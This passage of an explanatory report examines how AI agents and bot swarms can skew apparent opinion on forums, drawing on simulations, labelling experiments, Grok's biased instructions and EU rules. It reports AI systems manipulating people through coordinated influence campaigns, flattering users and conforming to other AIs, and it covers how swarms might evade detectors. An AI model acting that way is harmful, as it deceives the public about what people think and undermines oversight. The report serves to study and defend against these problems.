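The study doesn't establish that these bots used AI, though some news coverage called them AI bots. The bots only ticked multiple-choice answers, which a short script could do, and many responses came from a few internet addresses. The researchers couldn't check the department's classification or find out who was responsible. The department discarded the responses and the ban went ahead.

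As far as anyone knows, the bots changed nobody's mind, and in this case they didn't change the decision. But they show that bots can distort a count of responses without persuading anyone, because the count gives every account equal weight. Their 76% of the responses was more than enough to reverse the apparent majority. If the department had published the raw result, it would have been a false poll. In Andreoni's experiments, a true poll was enough to set off change in five of six societies.

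A 2026 European consultation on tobacco rules is an example of a mixture of people and AI. Eunews (2026) reports that it had received over 33,000 responses by June and that tobacco companies were encouraging customers to take part. Codes in Philip Morris shops led to a website that suggested talking points, most of them against stricter rules, and AI tools helped people write their responses. Customers who chose to send a response may well have held the view in it, although *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, by the anti-smoking campaign Generation Without Tobacco, treats the result as automatically generated manipulation. Counting AI accounts or AI-written text would therefore not settle how much of the opposition was real.

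### What simulated campaigns add

Nobody has observed a large swarm, so some researchers build their own. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 AI operators on a simulated platform with 10,000 simulated civilians, so the campaign had 9% of the accounts. They ran each campaign 13 times and compared each run with one that had the same civilians but no operators.

The operators made up 9% of the accounts and reached about half of the civilians. On a scale from 0 to 10, they raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 each, and in a separate campaign they lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. These shifts are small, but the shift in institutional trust was more than twice as large as the others, even though the campaigns had the same number of operators and the same reach. Much of the difference seems to come from how the civilians responded.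 Of the exposures that the simulation processed, 90% changed their trust in institutions, compared with about a third for the other two topics.

Olejnik and colleagues wrote the rule for how exposure changes views, and an AI model judged how persuasive each post was. They say the results don't estimate persuasion in the real world. The results do show that two campaigns with equal headcount and reach can have quite different effects, even in a simulation where everything else is under control.

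In a simulation by Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019, *Are social bots a real threat?*), bots that made up a much smaller share, 2% to 4% of the network, could tip the climate of opinion towards their side in two out of three cases. The simulation is based on the spiral of silence, the theory that people who feel outnumbered stop speaking, which makes their side look even smaller and silences more of them.

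That result depends on several assumptions. The simulated population was highly polarised between two camps, so there was no established majority to overturn. With two equal camps and no bots, each side would be expected to win half the time, so the bots raised their side's chances from about one half to two thirds. Their effect also depended on their position in the network and how densely it was connected. The model simulates whether people voice their opinions, and those who fall silent still hold the same views.

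If 3% of the accounts on a forum always spoke in favour of the street closure and the rest were evenly split, supporters would lead by 51.5% to 48.5%. Few readers would notice such a lead, but it could stop the most hesitant opponents from posting, and each one who stopped would widen it. On the actual street forum, most residents are against the closure, and the same 3% would still leave opponents with a large and visible majority.

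## Measures that raise the threshold or weaken the bias

If the street forum limited every account to two posts a day, the agents favouring the closure would get about 8% of residents' attention instead of 28%. Only labelling them as AI would probably change far less. Other measures make the agents' leanings less alike or less persistent, move agents to less prominent positions, add committed opponents, or rewrite the instructions behind an AI feature.

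### Mixing models with different leanings

Running the agents on models that lean differently can weaken a shared bias. If half of the forum's 400 agents moved to a model that writes for the closure as often as against it, the agents would divide about 270 to 130 instead of 340 to 60. This would halve their net majority from 280 to 140 without requiring any agent to post less.

Buying from several vendors doesn't guarantee this result. Developers seem to train on much of the same text, and models from competing companies took nearly the same positions in IssueBench and in the Swedish election study. A platform would have to choose models by their measured leanings on the question at hand.

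Giving agents different personas adds even less variety. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) gave agents different ages, occupations, locations, news habits and writing styles. In a pilot, the agents chose their own opening opinions, but they all hedged, and every measured opinion was exactly neutral. The researchers then assigned a range of starting attitudes, but the agents' opinions grew more alike as they talked, even when no campaign was trying to influence them.

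Tests for a common bias should therefore cover groups as well as single agents. Nasim and Fay compared each simulated campaign with a matching population that had no campaign. On some of their eight claims, the population's own drift accounted for a sizeable part of the campaign's apparent effect. A forum could run the same kind of test on the street question before it admits a model. A model from a different family should score the posts, as in Nasim and Fay's study, because a scorer with the same leaning might rate a slanted post as neutral. Small test groups could still miss some leanings, since Flint and colleagues found that some appear only in large groups.

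Variety among the agents can also help a committed group, since Pickering and colleagues found that a divided majority is easier to overturn. If varied agents each promoted a different plan for the street and residents followed them, the opposition to the closure would split into smaller camps.

### Agents that adapt to people

An owner can weaken an agent's commitment by telling it to take people's replies into account. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, halving the weight that agents give their leaning has the same effect as halving their share of attention. In Chen and colleagues' tangram game, imitative agents had relatively less influence over ideas, and agreement was no lower.

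The drawback is that adaptive agents support whichever side is ahead. This matters more when people haven't made up their minds. If residents have argued about the street for a year, 400 agents that join the majority mostly make the minority feel more alone. But if the council announced the plan this morning, the same agents could make the majority view in the first ten comments look like a consensus. It might be safer to instruct agents to answer people's arguments regardless of how many people hold them, or to stay out of disputes their owners haven't considered.

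Agents instructed to adapt to residents might also adapt to each other. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models conformed to a majority 13.3% of the time when they didn't know who the majority was, and 17.4% of the time when it consisted of fellow AIs. The difference is small, but labels that help residents recognise AI accounts could add to the problem by helping agents recognise them too. A platform could avoid this by showing agents only what residents write.

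### Posting limits and separate counts

Posting limits directly reduce the agents' share of residents' attention. If readers give an agent's post half the weight of a resident's, the 340 agents get 28% of that attention by posting ten times a day each. A limit of two posts a day would cut their share to 7.7%, and a limit of one would cut it to 4%, if residents, who average one post a day, kept posting as before. At 7.7%, the agents are below the critical mass of the original naming game but still just above that of the listener-only version. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model with λ = 0.3, the two-post limit cuts the shift in residents' opinion from 40% of the gap to 15%.

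A per-account posting limit across the whole forum would stop the shopkeeper's agent from answering most questions about deliveries, so it makes more sense to apply the limit only in threads about council decisions. Owners can also get round it by opening more accounts.

A forum could ask for proof that each account belongs to a different person. Schroeder and colleagues suggest passkeys (which replace passwords with a key on the user's device), other cryptographic credentials, and shared standards for reputation. They warn that millions of people lack formal identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that attackers can hijack verified accounts. Such proof also doesn't show who wrote a post, since a verified user can paste in text from an AI assistant.

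A forum can count people and AI agents separately without removing any posts. Suppose it holds a poll on the closure, and 120 residents vote for it and 480 against. If all 400 agents vote too, the total is 460 to 540, and the closure appears to have 46% support. With separate counts, residents would see that 20% of people and 85% of agents support it. This corrects a false signal that could lead hesitant residents to follow an apparent majority. It also gives adaptive agents a measure of human opinion alone.

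The forum has to know which accounts are agents, though. If it mistakes half of them for people, the "human" count shows 36% support, and residents may trust that number more because the forum claims to have removed the AI votes.

### Hubs and recommendation slots

In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, a committed group at the hubs of an uneven network needed about a sixth as many members as a randomly placed one. A forum could therefore concentrate its limits on hubs by keeping agents out of moderator roles and pinned posts, and by no longer recommending their posts to people who don't follow them. The retired teacher's agent would keep its 800 regular readers, who chose it, but the forum would stop recommending its summaries to everyone else. If these limits halved the visibility of all the agents' posts, the agents' share of attention would fall from 28% to 17%.

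Chen and colleagues suggest using network structure to regulate agents' influence in mixed groups but leave testing this to future research. Limiting hubs might not stop malicious agents, because Schroeder and colleagues say these could work from the edges of a network, where early mobilisation often begins. They also warn that if ranking systems fall back on follower counts and verification badges to cope with AI posts, attention would shift to celebrities and major brands, making ordinary members less visible along with the agents.

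### What labels change

Labeling the agents' posts as AI-written should reduce their influence if people discount what AI writes, but the evidence is mixed. The tangram players were less willing to adopt wording they attributed to AI, at least while there were few agents, and Chen and colleagues argue that hiding which participants are AI suppresses this protective reaction. However, experiments on persuasion have found that a plain label makes little or no difference.

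Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The rise differed by only 0.1 points between readers who saw the AI label and readers who saw no label, although almost 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. Older readers, however, reacted less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. The word "expert" may have offset some distrust, and the researchers deliberately chose topics on which few people had firm views.

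*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a test of labels in conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each chatted with the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
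| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

People learned almost nothing new from the plain label, because 98% to 99% of every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore don't extend the result to feeds, where readers may not know who wrote a post. The fuller disclosure halved the shift. It also led people to judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and to support stronger penalties for the campaign. The effect could weaken as people get used to such notices, and it depends on campaigns describing themselves honestly.

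More explicit warnings don't always reduce an AI's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on a sycophantic AI system, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Among 2,610 people, a basic AI notice had no detectable effect on how they saw the system. Warnings about its sycophancy slightly lowered their trust in it but did little to reduce its influence.

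Labels may also help least when residents are unsure. In research that Tsuchiya and Baba review, people conformed less to robots than to other people in simple visual tasks, but their conformity to robots grew when the task was uncertain, such as judging someone's emotions.

The fuller disclosure would reveal little on the street forum, because no owner gave an agent instructions about streets. The closest equivalent would be a notice that all the AI accounts in the thread run on one model, and that this model tends to favour such proposals. None of these experiments tested such a notice. Even if it halved the weight of the agents' posts, the agents would still have 17% of residents' attention, more than twice their share under the two-post limit.

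### Adding committed opponents

A majority is safer if some of its own members never change their minds. Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, extended the naming game to two committed groups, with shares p_A and p_B:

dn_A/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_A n_AB + (3/2) p_A n_AB − p_B n_A

dn_B/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_B n_AB + (3/2) p_B n_AB − p_A n_B

The two terms with p_B are new. They do for B what the committed supporters of A already did for A. Solving the equations for a population that starts with a B majority gives these thresholds:

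| Committed to B | Committed to A needed to overturn B | Lead that A's group needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8% | 9.8 points |
| 5% | 11.1% | 6.1 points |
| 10% | 12.9% | 2.9 points |
| 16.2% | 16.2% | None |

Committed opponents raise the threshold, but by much less than their own number. If 440 accounts, or 10% of the forum, belonged to residents who would never accept the closure, it would take about 570 committed agents to overturn the majority instead of 430. The lead the agents need also shrinks as both groups grow. In one simulated network of 200 people, the B majority was still in place after 2,500 steps when 10% were committed to each side, but it collapsed within 250 steps when 12.5% were committed to A.

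The last row marks √10 − 3, or 16.23%. If either group is larger, the population has only one stable state, and further recruits to either side move opinion gradually. Two equal groups above that size produce deadlock. With 20% committed to each side, the population settles at 43% for A, 43% for B and 14% who know both words. Xie and colleagues suggest the American dispute over climate change as a possible example. Deadlock prevents a sudden takeover, but it also prevents the forum from agreeing on anything, including a good compromise.

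A platform could use its own AI agents to oppose the biased ones. Schroeder and colleagues propose defensive agents that post accurate counter-arguments under human supervision, with a watermark that identifies them as AI. They would use these agents only where a detector has found manipulation, because a flood of defensive posts could drown out people just as an attack could.

Such agents may not do their job reliably. Nasim and Fay gave two opposed AI campaigns equal budgets for sending messages to a population of AI agents. The campaigners didn't always argue for their assigned side, particularly when it conflicted with established evidence. The population's opinions also followed the evidence for a claim more closely than they followed either campaigner's goal. This helps defenders who are right on the facts, but the street closure is partly a question of values, and defenders running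 on the forum's usual model might end up conceding that the closure is a good idea. Timing was also a problem, because whichever fixed spending schedules the two sides chose, at least one side could have done better by switching to another.

### One line in Grok's instructions

Some bias comes from the instructions a platform gives its AI, and the platform can remove it by editing them. On X, the "Explain this post" button prompts the AI model Grok to give background on a post. X publishes the instructions behind the button, including four guidelines for a good answer. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis and colleagues used these instructions to reproduce the feature and test it on posts about abortion.

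The study used 78 posts from 2016, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. Grok explained each post five times and made three claims each time, or 1,170 in total. Another model, gpt-5.4, judged which side each claim supported. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims agreed with the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims agreed and only 4% opposed. A statistical model that accounts for repeated answers to the same post estimated that claims agreed with pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than with pro-choice posts, and opposed them 4 points less often.

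The researchers then left out one guideline at a time. Without the third, which tells Grok to provide "truthful and based insights" and challenge mainstream narratives, neither gap was statistically significant. Including it widened the agreement gap by 20 points and the opposition gap by 5. Without it, an agreement gap of about 4 points remained, which could be chance or a bias too small to detect with 78 posts.

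Deleting a line takes a platform almost no effort, and nobody loses a post or an account. But it removes only the bias that the line introduced. In the same study, models that edited posts slanted the text even though their instructions told them to preserve the writer's meaning. Adding a slanted line is just as easy, and outsiders could trace this one only because X had published the text. The audit covered one topic, and the researchers queried Grok through its developer interface instead of pressing the button on X.

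### Proposals against swarms

Schroeder and colleagues propose several measures against malicious swarms. Platforms would search continuously for accounts that act in concert, and independent auditors would check these detectors. Before elections, researchers would release simulated swarms into artificial copies of a network to find out what the detectors miss. Users could install an "AI shield", a program on their device that marks posts likely to come from a swarm and lets them hide those posts or rank them lower.

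Under the programme, developers would test how persuasive their models are before release and publish the scores. Companies would disclose within 24 hours whether an account that interacts with users is human or automated. The programme would also include regulation of the market in paid manipulation and a United Nations-backed observatory to collect warning signs from platforms and verify incidents.

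Much of this programme is designed to find an adversary. The street forum doesn't have one, so an observatory would find no campaign to verify. The shield fits the forum better, since residents tired of near-identical posts can hide them whether or not anybody planned them. The tests before release could be useful if they also reported the direction of a model's bias.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

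The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems, and its Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, both bear on the forum. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted changes to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that the changes postponed most duties for high-risk systems but kept the August 2026 start date for transparency rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and argues that they only gave the EU more time. In the table, a provider is a company that supplies an AI system or model, and a deployer is whoever uses the system.

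| Rule | Applies from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | February 2025 | No harmful AI-based manipulation or deception |
| AI Act, contact with AI | 2 August 2026 | Providers make sure people know they are dealing with AI |
| AI Act, text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 | Deployers disclose that AI wrote or altered a text meant to inform the public |
| AI Act, marking of output | 2 August 2026, perhaps later for some systems | Providers mark AI output and offer tools to detect the mark |
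| AI Act, systems intended to influence votes | 2 December 2027 | Risk management, bias testing and human oversight |
| DSA, very large platforms | Already applies | Platforms assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo audits and give vetted researchers data |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page confirms the date of the manipulation ban. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives 2 December 2026 for the marking duty, so some providers may have had until this month to comply. Both dates have now passed.

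The rule on public-interest text comes closest to covering the street thread, but it has wide exceptions. It doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Grosereanu (2026), in *Firmele nu trebuie să eticheteze orice text făcut cu AI*, reports that the Commission's guidelines don't require companies to label every text they write with AI. The Act also doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, which probably exempts the student and the retired teacher. The shopkeeper's agent might fall under the rule if a forum post about the closure counts as informing the public.

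None of these rules requires anyone to check whether many agents lean the same way. The ban on manipulation is hard to apply when nobody set out to manipulate residents, and the rule on influencing votes covers only systems intended to influence them. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they test them, but Tsirtsis and colleagues say it is unclear whether this includes tests for slanted text. They also doubt that such a slant would count as a systemic risk under the Act's extra duties for the largest models.

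The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, which include X and LinkedIn but not a city forum. These platforms must examine risks to elections and civic discourse. Tsirtsis and colleagues write that it is uncertain whether a court would count biased AI edits as such a risk, and that enforcement is doubtful because large technology companies oppose the rules.

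### Legitimate speech and useful AI

Measures against agents can also silence people, such as an owner who wants an agent to speak for them or a resident who relies on an assistant because they struggle to write in the local language. Agents can help a group too. Chen and colleagues recommend a small share of agents where people want help reaching agreement on their own terms, and a larger share where a group needs to avoid agreeing too soon. If the agents are right about the closure, weakening them would protect a mistaken majority. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments could use persuasive chatbots to inform people, and that disclosing the persuasive aim could make people distrust the sender.

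Supporters of these measures can reply that most of them leave every argument available. On a forum with a posting limit, residents can still read the best case for the closure. They see it less often, so they are less likely to believe, wrongly, that hundreds of neighbours reached it independently. Separate counts, published instructions and tests of models' leanings don't remove any posts. If a limit applies to every account, no moderator has to decide which opinions deserve protection.

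This reply is much weaker for measures that require a platform to tell people from programs. A detector that mistakes one resident in a hundred for an agent would misclassify 40 of the forum's 4,000 residents, and people who write with an assistant would probably be overrepresented among them. The human count would then leave out their votes on a decision about their own street, so the forum would need a quick way for them to correct the mistake before the council votes.
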